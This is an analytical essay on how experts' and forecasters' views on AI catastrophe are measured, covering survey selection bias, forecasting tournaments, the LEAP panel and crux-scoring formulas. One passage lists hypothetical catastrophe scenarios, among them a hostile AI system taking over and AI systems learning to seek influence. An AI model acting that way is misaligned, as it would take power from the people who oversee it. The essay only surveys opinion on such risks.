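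An organiser conceded that the guests were selected for their views, which seemed fair for an event about existential risk, but doubted that the memos influenced the answers much. Attendees' votes soon determined which memos were prominent, and many people had probably answered before reading them, though the organiser didn't have full data on this. If the survey form recorded when each answer arrived, comparing early and late answers would help to show whether the memos had an effect. I expect any effect to be largest on the funding questions, since most attendees had presumably held views on dates and risk for years.

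Another commenter thought the organiser had missed Kulveit's point, because several other groups also worry about existential risk. The commenter listed five:

- people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation known for its pessimism about AI
- the movement to pause AI development
- academic machine-learning researchers
- people who study risks from many interacting AI systems and from politics
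- people around Anthropic, who are more favourable to racing

An attendee estimated that two or three of the five groups were decently represented. The commenter then proposed checking instead whether the organisers had invited the few people in each group who most strongly criticise the consensus, and expected the Summit to get a middling score.

Anyone with the guest list could do this check without knowing how common each view is. But a few critics among 59 respondents would barely change the median, so an event could pass the check and still publish unrepresentative averages. The check seems better suited to a team, where even one critic can raise an objection that nobody else would have thought of.

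### How selection changes the spread

Selecting people for their beliefs also changes how much they appear to disagree. Suppose everyone in a field gives a P(doom), and the answers follow a bell curve in log-odds, centred on 5%. An organiser invites only people above the median.

| Group | Middle half of answers | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole field | 1.3% to 16.9% | 16 | 15 |
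| The more worried half | 9.1% to 34.4% | 25 | 5 |

The guests are closer together in log-odds but further apart in percentage points, because a given step in log-odds covers more points near 50% than near 1%. The Summit results show a similar pattern. Their interquartile range was 36 points, compared with 19 for the no-deadline question in Grace's survey. But moving someone from the lower quartile to the upper one would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6 for the Summit group, and about 25 for the AI researchers if their lower quartile was 1%.

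A guest list limited to AI safety leaders excludes most people with low estimates of AI risk. Few of the unconcerned experts in Field's survey, for example, would be invited. Selection also affects timeline estimates, since someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to make a career of preventing its dangers.

Selecting on one belief narrows another only to the extent that the two are correlated. Let r be their correlation in the whole field, and let k be the fraction of variance that remains in the belief used for selection. If the relationship is linear, with even scatter around the line, the fraction of variance that remains in the other belief is

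1 − r²(1 − k).

If worry about AI follows a bell curve and a team hires only from the more worried half, the variance in worry falls to 36% of its original value (k = 0.36). A second belief, such as how a catastrophe would happen, keeps 96% of its variance if its correlation with worry (r) is 0.25, and 59% if r is 0.8. So a team that hires only worried people may lose little of the disagreement about how a catastrophe would happen, if the two beliefs are weakly correlated.

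### Two surveys from 2021

People who worry about AI risk disagree about how AI would cause a catastrophe. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reports answers from 75 of the 135 researchers contacted at AI safety and governance organisations in August 2020. Respondents were asked to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to give probabilities for five scenarios and for "other scenarios". The five were a rapid takeover by a single hostile AI system, a collective failure of many AI systems that had accidentally learned to seek influence, a gradual loss of human influence to AI systems that pursue easily measured goals, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse.

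The five scenarios had similar medians, between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Individual answers were much more lopsided. Every scenario got 70% or more from at least one person, and 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios. Answers were on average 9 to 18 percentage points from the mean, depending on the scenario. That distance would have been about 28 points if respondents had split evenly into six groups, each certain of a different scenario. Few respondents were confident in their answers, and the median self-rating was 2 on a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain") to 6 ("completely certain").

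Clarke and colleagues also asked for the overall probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, and got a median of 10% and a mean of 23%. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI put a similar question to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future will be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30% and the mean was about 40%. These figures are much higher than Clarke's, although Clarke's question should have had the higher answers because it also covered misuse.

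The mix of respondents explains part of the difference. Of the people who named an employer, 5 of 27 in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with 1 of 43 in Clarke's. The mean answer was 80% among MIRI staff and about 21% among OpenAI staff. Without the MIRI staff and the people who named no employer, Bensinger's mean falls to 28%, fairly close to Clarke's. But Bensinger's median is still 26%, so something else probably contributed. Bensinger pointed to the response format, since Clarke's respondents chose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal.

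The choice of panellists can even change whether a panel agrees or disagrees with a statement. CaML's *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?* compares a panel of 14 researchers with an open vote held in 2026. CaML is a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings. Both groups rated the statement that, at the margin, work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale) from AI is more important than work on existential risks. On a scale from −5 to +5, the panel averaged +1.2 and the voters −1.2. Howie Lempel objected that about five of the 14 panellists seemed to work mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, and at least two more were unusually focused on suffering. Hardly anyone would say that close to half of core alignment researchers work on such topics. CaML had listed the bias among its caveats and agreed that it belonged near the top.

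### What researchers think their colleagues believe

CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies II* notes that many people its organisers had spoken to had very different intuitions about where the alignment community stands.

In 2017, Bensinger first predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a permanent and drastic loss of future value from unsolved technical safety problems. On the closest question in his later survey, 11 of 19 respondents (58%) did. He thought the field had probably changed since 2017, but accepted that his prediction may have been wrong from the start. Another forecaster guessed too low, expecting a median of 10% on the same question when the actual median was 20%.

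Few surveys have tested such impressions systematically. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) did so for natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Its respondents were the 327 computational linguists mentioned earlier, about 5% of the researchers who had recently published at least two papers in the field's main venues. They said whether they agreed with a series of statements, then predicted what percentage of all such researchers would agree with each, choosing among five bands such as 20–40%.

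| Statement | Average prediction | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve any important practical problem in NLP | 47% | 17% |
| NLP researchers should make more use of insights from related sciences | 53% | 82% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 65% | 88% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 58% | 72% |
| Most recent research on explainable models is on the wrong track | 36% | 50% |
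| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 49% | 51% |

The survey took place months before ChatGPT launched, so the right-hand column is a poor guide to opinion today. The gaps between the columns matter more here. A newcomer who relied on colleagues' impressions would have thought nearly half the field believed scaling was enough, when only about one in six did.

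Part of this may be ignorance. People who don't know what their colleagues think will tend to guess near 50%, and random choices among the five bands would average exactly 50%. Michael and colleagues raise this possibility, and it could explain the predictions of 47% and 53%. It can't explain the answers on explainable models, where opinion was evenly divided but respondents guessed 36%. Similarly, half of respondents thought explicit linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems, but the average prediction was in the thirties. Michael and colleagues suspect that vocal people on social media distort others' impressions.

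Respondents' confidence in their predictions did not track their accuracy. Those who were "completely confident" had the largest average error of any group, at 20.9 percentage points, and those who were "slightly confident" had the smallest, at 18.5. Respondents did correctly see that the field was divided over whether AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, with 58% saying it should.

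Alignment researchers make similar mistakes about one another, according to AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. AE Studio, a for-profit company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in 2024. Respondents rated statements beginning "I think", then the same statements beginning "I think the community believes". Most did not expect AGI within five years but thought the community did. They also wrongly expected their colleagues to see work on AI capabilities and work on alignment as incompatible, and to be pessimistic about making significant progress on alignment before AGI arrives.

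Respondents were much better at predicting which technical research directions their colleagues found promising than at predicting their colleagues' timelines. Papers, grants and job adverts show what people want to work on, but researchers don't have to publish their timelines, and those with the most alarming ones may talk about them most.

The sample was a weakness because AE Studio recruited nearly all its respondents through posts on two online forums. One reader, who had abandoned the survey partway through, suspected that those who finished were mostly junior. AE Studio replied that about 80% had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. Still, the survey compares predictions about a whole community with the answers of 125 volunteers, so if the volunteers were unusual, an accurate prediction would look like a mistake. This may have happened in AE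 Studio's parallel survey of effective altruists, who rated work on AI risk as less promising than they expected the community to. In reply to a critic, AE Studio acknowledged that these respondents' predictions were closer to the results of a 2020 survey than their own views were.

The NLP survey has the same problem, though the sample alone can't easily explain its largest gaps between predicted and actual views. For example, academics were probably over-represented and were especially keen on drawing on related sciences, but 68% of industry respondents also agreed with doing so, well above the 53% that people predicted.

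### Is the view really missing?

A team leader who thinks nobody on her team holds a certain view is usually going by what people say. Suppose 20% of a field holds the view, and her ten-person team is a random draw from that field. The chance that none of them holds it is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. Suppose also that each person who holds it has a 30% chance of mentioning it at work. Then the leader will hear nothing in 54% of such teams, but in four fifths of those, at least one person holds the view.

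Silence is better evidence that nobody holds a view when a team hires like-minded people. If only 5% of the people it hires hold the view, the view is absent from 70% of the teams where nobody mentions it. Both calculations use invented rates of speaking up, and the surveys above cover whole fields, where opinions are harder to judge than among ten colleagues. But before advertising for a dissenter, a leader can easily check whether the team already has one by asking everyone for their own credences and their guess at the team's median.

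The answers should be anonymous, although in a small team people may recognise one another's. One respondent to Clarke's survey, which seemed to be anonymous, still felt uneasy about putting 65% on outcomes they assumed reputable colleagues would put at 10%. If the poll shows that someone on the team already holds the missing view, the leader may not need to hire for it, but she does need to find out why that person hasn't spoken up.

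## Forecasting panels and tournaments

Unlike the surveys described so far, a forecasting tournament pays people for accuracy, which gives them a reason to think harder. Researchers can also check later who was right. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and use forecasts, held a tournament on threats to humanity's survival. The institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade one another, and whether people who forecast the near future well hold particular views about the distant future.

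### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. About half were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons, climate change and pandemics. The others were superforecasters, generalists with top accuracy records in earlier tournaments. Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing a year in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The 172 questions ranged from AI test scores a few years ahead to human extinction by 2100. Participants made and discussed their forecasts in four stages, with rewards for good arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

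According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute, experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters at 0.38%. The gap is less than three percentage points, but moving someone from 0.38% to 3% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about eight. This question covered only extinction, while the one Grace and colleagues put to AI researchers also counted futures in which people survive but lose power.

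*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views over four months of discussion, even though participants had an incentive to share their best arguments. They had time to study one another's numbers and reasons, which comes fairly close to the common knowledge that Aumann's theorem assumes.

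Karger and colleagues think the result would be puzzling if participants had weighed evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but less so if they had looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed. People have less reason to look for flaws in a forecast for 2100 than in a forecast of next year's test score, because being wrong about 2100 won't embarrass them. In line with this account, the participants who were most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried other people were about the long run.

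The contrast between short-run and long-run forecasts is weak evidence of bias, because an unbiased person could produce it. Someone who expects dangerous AI to arrive in 2045 should give unremarkable forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Overestimating other people's worry is harder to explain without bias, although it could come from having mostly worried colleagues. Confirmation-seeking should also affect sceptics, whose forecasts for 2100 are no more likely to embarrass them than anyone else's. The explanation may well be right, but it doesn't show which side's estimate is further from the truth.

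### Who was right about AI progress

By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports the probabilities that each group had given to those outcomes. Both groups had underestimated AI, and superforecasters had underestimated it more.

| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Ratio |
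|---|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

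The ratios in the right-hand column are likelihood ratios. An observer who had trusted both groups equally about AI progress should now lean towards the experts, since each result was at least twice as probable under their forecasts. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, but this is valid only if the results were independent. All four depended on how fast language models improved, so the evidence for the experts is a good deal weaker than that.

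Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, partly because superforecasters expected less progress than experts in both AI and climate technology. Their lower forecasts were further from the outcome for AI but closer for climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

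The institute had hoped to use accuracy on short-run questions to judge whose long-run risk estimates to trust. It found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100, none of them statistically significant. With 169 people, a correlation of zero has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.15 to 0.15, so this accuracy score can't have been strongly related to views on risk.

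The score may be a poor measure of insight into AI, though. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The algorithms did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A participant could therefore score well by expecting little to happen, even without understanding a technology that was changing quickly. Results on the AI questions suggest that experts understood AI progress better, and experts were also more worried, but accurate forecasts of mathematics scores are only weak evidence that someone can forecast extinction accurately.

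Forecasts made after the tournament had similar errors. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and Todd calculates that a reader would have done well to expect what they promised within six months to take six to 18 months.

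More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. It would be another clear failure for superforecasters on AI progress if he has. The result would favour them only slightly if he hasn't, because both groups thought that more likely.

### A panel that answers every month

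In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which can track how people's views change, unlike a tournament held once. Its members answer five or six questions roughly once a month, and it is due to run for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 people in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public, for comparison.

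Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys. They can also win prizes for accuracy under a proper scoring rule, which means they maximise their expected payment by reporting their true credences. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90, while Grace's survey took about 15.

Only 280 of the 4,013 people on the institute's lists for the four professions took part, or 7%. In industry the share was 3.5%. The remaining experts came from other sources, including recommendations by people already invited. Experts with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of the original list but 28% of respondents, while staff of leading AI companies made up 18% of the list but 8% of respondents. When Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to under-represented groups, the main results barely changed. This weighting can only help with differences the researchers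 could observe, so it can't correct for the absence of sceptical economists who declined because they thought the exercise was silly but otherwise resembled those who accepted.

Forecasts differed little between the four professions, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. A team of computer scientists that wants a different view of AI progress therefore can't count on getting one by hiring an economist. Experts and superforecasters also mostly agreed, though experts tended to expect somewhat more progress. Panel members did disagree a lot, but mostly with others in their own profession. For example, when forecasting the share of 2040 revenue from newly approved US drugs that would come from AI-discovered ones, a quarter of experts expected more than half and another quarter expected less than a tenth.

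The panel repeats some questions, so it can also show individuals changing their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, among experts who had answered before, the share who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%.

### Doubt within people and disagreement between them

For many questions about quantities, Murphy and colleagues asked each expert for a median and for 25th and 75th percentiles, the values that the expert thought the outcome had a 25% and a 75% chance of falling below. Readers can therefore separate how unsure the experts are from how much they disagree, which they can't do with Grace's averaged curves.

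A few lines of algebra show why the formula given earlier for arrival dates holds. Suppose there are n experts, and expert i's forecast is a probability distribution with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ². Pick an expert at random and then draw a value X from her distribution. Doing this many times produces the pooled distribution of the whole panel. Its mean, M, is the average of the experts' means. Its variance is the average squared distance of X from M, and for any one expert that distance splits into two parts:

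X − M = (X − μᵢ) + (μᵢ − M).

Squaring the right-hand side gives (X − μᵢ)², (μᵢ − M)² and a cross term, 2(X − μᵢ)(μᵢ − M). For a given expert, μᵢ − M is a fixed number, and X − μᵢ averages zero because μᵢ is the mean of her distribution. The cross term therefore vanishes on average. Averaging what remains over all the experts gives

total variance = (1/n) Σ σᵢ² + (1/n) Σ (μᵢ − M)².

The first sum is within-person uncertainty and the second is between-person disagreement.

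For example, suppose three experts forecast a percentage, with means of 10, 20 and 60 and a standard deviation of 20 each. The within-person variance is 20², or 400. The average of the means is 30, so the means lie 20 below, 10 below and 30 above it. The between-person variance is (400 + 100 + 900)/3, or about 467. Disagreement accounts for 467 of the total variance of 867, or 54%. The table compares this case with two variations.

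| Experts' means | Standard deviation of each | Within-person variance | Between-person variance | Share due to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 60 | 20 | 400 | 467 | 54% |
| 10, 20, 30 | 20 | 400 | 67 | 14% |
| 10, 20, 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 467 | 23% |

Replacing the one outlying expert with a moderate cuts the share of variance that lies between experts from 54% to 14%. Doubling everyone's uncertainty instead cuts it to 23%, without bringing their estimates any closer together. A researcher who wants to know whether a group is converging should therefore look at the variance between experts directly, rather than at its share of the total.

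Murphy and colleagues divided the variance in forecasts into each person's own uncertainty and disagreement between people. Across all the questions that allowed this analysis, uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement for 51%. For the percentage of US working hours in which people will use generative AI, disagreement accounted for 35% of the variance in forecasts for 2025 and 47% in forecasts for 2030. The standard deviation of the experts' means rose from about 3 percentage points for 2025 to 15 for 2030, and the typical uncertainty of a single expert rose from about 5 points to 16.

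These figures depend on the curve that the researchers fitted to each expert's three numbers, because variance is sensitive to the extremes and they didn't ask about those. For working hours, however, the raw answers show a similar pattern. The middle half of experts' medians for 2030 ran from 9% to 30%, and a typical expert's own middle range ran from 9% to 28%, so experts disagreed with each other about as much as a typical expert was uncertain about her own forecast. If experts are overconfident, their own ranges are too narrow, and disagreement should account for less than half of the total variance.

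The half-and-half result doesn't apply to P(doom). A catastrophe either happens or doesn't, so a person who gives it probability p always has a within-person variance of p(1 − p). If one of the institute's sceptics from the first section gives 0.12% and one of its concerned participants gives 20%, their average is about 10% and the total variance is 0.0905. Only 0.0099 of that, or 11%, is disagreement between them, even though the odds they give differ by a factor of 208.

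### Votes reported as probabilities

Murphy and colleagues initially misreported a headline figure from one of the panel's first questions. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panellists would say, at that time, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. In the original version of their report, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert thought there was a 23% chance of rapid progress.

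Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that a share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance that AI will progress so fast that every panellist calls it rapid, and that otherwise none of them will. She expects an average share of 23%. Another expert is certain that progress will be moderate and that 23% of panellists will wrongly call it rapid. He also answers 23%, but he gives rapid progress no chance. Similarly, a candidate whom pollsters expect to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election.

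The wording of the question adds to the problem. If the expert who expects all or nothing reads it as asking for the most likely result, she should answer 0%, because a 77% chance of no votes is larger than a 23% chance of unanimity. Her answer equals her probability of rapid progress only if she reports the average and expects panellists to vote unanimously and correctly.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about votes because no official statistic will show in 2030 whether AI progress was rapid, and a vote gives it something to score forecasts against. A forum member who writes as titotal persuaded the institute that presenting the votes as probabilities was an error, and it changed both the report and its announcement of the panel, *Introducing LEAP*. In the corrected text, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The data are still useful as a forecast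 of future opinion, but the 23% is not experts' probability of rapid progress.

### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

In the panel's ninth wave, from May to June 2026, experts estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). They gave one estimate assuming slow AI progress up to 2030, which leaves AI as a capable assistant to human workers, and another assuming rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) later reported the medians with no scenario assumed.

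| Deadline | Slow progress to 2030 | No scenario assumed | Rapid progress to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The median is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times as high for 2030. These ratios don't measure how much risk faster progress would add by itself, because an expert told to assume rapid progress may also infer that governments failed to slow it down or that companies were racing. But in their written comments, both optimists and pessimists said that speed itself was dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt.

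The forecasters disagreed about how people would respond to AI. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and provoke protective laws before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. Others were less confident of that. Two people with identical AI timelines could still disagree on this point.

Another dispute in the comments was partly about definitions. Some panellists thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. Others saw a substantial risk of catastrophes without AI, such as a nuclear war or a natural pandemic. If AI helps someone design a virus, it isn't obvious whether the resulting pandemic is an AI catastrophe. Panellists who classified such cases differently would give different probabilities even if they agreed about everything that would happen. The median expert attributed about two thirds of this century's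 catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow.

The panel gave catastrophe low probabilities, but its experts and superforecasters thought AI was likely to do serious harm. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median member of the public gave 35%. The median superforecaster gave 70%, although superforecasters had been the most doubtful about extinction in 2022.

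A median of 10% could come from a panel whose members all answered close to 10%, or from one divided between 1% and 50%. It is well below the 25% median at the Summit on Existential Security, but the Summit asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment. Disempowerment need not kill anyone, so the two groups may disagree less than the figures suggest. They may also disagree more, because the panel was asked about catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity, and most of those would fall short of extinction.

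In September 2026 the institute also began publishing the median forecast of four leading AI models for a similar event, which was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. For 2050 the models ranged from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The institute notes that one model had matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July 2026. That is a good reason to consult models about next year but a weaker reason to trust their figures for 2100, because among the people in the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had no detectable relationship with views on long-run risk.

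### Pace or effects

Two people who disagree about AI's impact may expect different rates of progress, or they may expect the same progress to have different effects. In the first section, for example, one applicant doubted that human-level AI would arrive soon and another doubted that it would be dangerous. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, tried to measure how much each difference matters. They collected economic forecasts from academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public.

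The median respondent in every group expected AI capabilities to advance substantially by 2030 and the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, somewhat above the 2.0% typical of official and private medium-run forecasts. When told to assume rapid AI progress, experts forecast growth of around 4% a year. They also expected the share of adults who work or are looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of that decline, or some 10 million jobs, to AI. Changes this large have happened before.

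A simplified example shows how a growth forecast can be taken apart. If q is a person's credence in rapid progress, r is the growth she expects in that case and s is the growth she expects otherwise, then her overall forecast is

qr + (1 − q)s.

Suppose Dana, Erik and Farah all expect 2% growth without rapid progress.

| Forecaster | Credence in rapid progress | Growth if progress is rapid | Overall forecast | Forecast if all had Dana's credence |
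|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 20% | 3% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Erik | 60% | 3% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Farah | 20% | 9% | 3.4% | 3.4% |

Dana and Erik disagree only about the pace of progress, so giving everyone Dana's credence in rapid progress removes the difference between them. The gap between Dana and Farah stays the same, because they disagree about what rapid progress would do. Karger and colleagues decomposed the variance in experts' forecasts and found that the disagreement came mainly from beliefs about the effects of highly capable AI, and less from beliefs about pace.

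Part of that disagreement may still be about how capable the imagined AI is rather than about economics. Everyone reads the same description of rapid progress, but one person may picture systems that barely satisfy it and another may picture systems far beyond it. Readers differed in this way over the panel's slow scenario. One critic thought it described something close to AGI, while one of the report's authors mentioned people who thought AI had already reached it.

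Growth forecasts can also be very high, and one forecaster with an extreme answer can add more variance than many who differ slightly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the panel's tenth wave, from June to July 2026. If progress to 2030 is rapid, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050 and gave a one-in-ten chance to growth of at least 10%. So experts who disagree about the effects of capable AI are often unsure of them as well.

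Nobody has shown that the same pattern holds for catastrophe, but a rough calculation suggests that views about pace explain only part of that disagreement too. The median expert's odds of an AI catastrophe by 2100 are about 5.4 times as high assuming rapid progress as assuming slow progress. The institute's sceptics and concerned participants gave odds that differed by a factor of 208 for a somewhat different event. If every sceptic were certain of slow progress, every concerned participant were certain of rapid progress, and both groups responded to pace as the median expert does, pace would explain about a third of the gap between them in log-odds. The rest would have to come from other beliefs, such as how controllable capable AI would be and whether people would react in time, and even a conclusive answer about how fast AI is improving would not change those.

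## Adversarial collaborations and the search for cruxes

If the pace of AI progress explains only part of the disagreement about catastrophe, other beliefs must explain the rest. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute looked for those beliefs through an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to learn why they disagree. Each side has to describe the other's view fairly, and both try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the full results, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in 2025.

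The organisers recruited eleven sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, from the institute's 2022 tournament. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and had stood out for their reasoning and willingness to collaborate. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. To find them, the organisers began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the study, and then searched more widely. They expected everyone in this group to give a probability above 10%, but three gave 10% or less.

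Everyone forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A future in which people live comfortably under AI rule would not count.

For eight weeks, the participants argued on a private forum and wrote forecasts. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other group, in which the two summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

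The median sceptic's credence rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. That narrowed the gap by a fifth in percentage points but by only 8% in log-odds. Some of the narrowing had nothing to do with the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments or the public had started to respond to AI risk. The study had no control group that forecast twice without debating, so we can't tell how far the estimates would have moved anyway.

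Participants in adversarial collaborations rarely abandon their original theory. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025) reports that about 34% of the scholars surveyed said beliefs had changed, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. Opponents in other fields can often run an experiment together, but the two sides in the AI study could only name the evidence they would look at, most of which isn't due until 2030.

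Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: the two sides didn't understand each other, expected different things by 2030, expected different things in the longer run, or disagreed about matters beyond AI.

### Whether the two sides understood each other

After the 2022 tournament, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk. That explanation is unlikely to apply to the participants in the adversarial collaboration, who spent 80 hours on those arguments. At the end of the study, they listed the best arguments on each side, and the lists mostly matched. Concerned participants knew that sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and that the case for AI risk was too theoretical. Sceptics knew that concerned participants thought AI was progressing fast and that nobody knew how to align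 it.

A reader of the institute's summary noticed that the concerned group's own list began with the argument that many things must go right for humanity to survive, but the sceptics' version of the list left this out. At least one sceptic had heard the argument in a call, though the sceptics may not have seen how much it mattered to the other side.

The organisers never asked participants whether the other group understood them, but some participants said without being asked that it didn't. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against this explanation "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because someone can summarise an argument accurately without understanding why anyone finds it convincing.

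### Two ways to score a crux

To test the second explanation, the participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of the most promising and about an hour each on four. For each crux C, they gave the probability that it would happen and their credence in the catastrophe, U, if it did. The researchers then worked out what each person's credence should be if it didn't:

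P(U | not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U | C)] / [1 − P(C)].

Value of information is how much the answer to a question is expected to move one person's credence. The study's version is based on the log score, the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to whatever happened. If p is the right probability and a forecaster uses q instead, her expected loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

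KL(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

Before learning the answer to C, she is using P(U) when she should be using either P(U | C) or P(U | not C). The value of information is her average loss from this:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U | C) ‖ P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U | not C) ‖ P(U)).

The best possible question would reveal whether the catastrophe happens, so the study also reports each VOI as a percentage of that maximum.

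Value of discrimination is how much the answer is expected to narrow the gap between two people. If their credences are a and b, the study measures their disagreement by adding the divergences in both directions:

D(a, b) = KL(a ‖ b) + KL(b ‖ a).

Writing out both terms and collecting them gives

D(a, b) = (a − b) × (log-odds of a − log-odds of b).

So D is the gap in probability multiplied by the gap in log-odds, and a pair scores high only if they are far apart on both scales. The value of discrimination is today's disagreement minus the disagreement expected once the answer is known:

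VOD = D now − [w × D if C happens + (1 − w) × D if it doesn't].

Here w is the probability of C. The pair usually disagree about that too, so the researchers multiply the two people's odds on C, take the square root, and convert the result back into a probability. A crux with a positive VOD should bring the pair closer together, and one with a negative VOD should move them further apart.

### An example

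Suppose a sceptic and a concerned researcher consider the same crux. The VOI figures use base-10 logarithms, which reproduce the study's own worked examples.

| | Credence now | Probability of the crux | Credence if yes | Credence if no | VOI | Share of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.1% | 10% | 0.6% | 0.044% | 0.00033 | 9.6% |
| Concerned researcher | 25% | 40% | 34% | 19% | 0.0062 | 2.5% |

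The answer is worth about 19 times as much to the concerned researcher as to the sceptic, but it would give the sceptic a larger share of what she could learn. The sceptic is so confident there will be no catastrophe that even a perfect prediction would, on average, tell her little.

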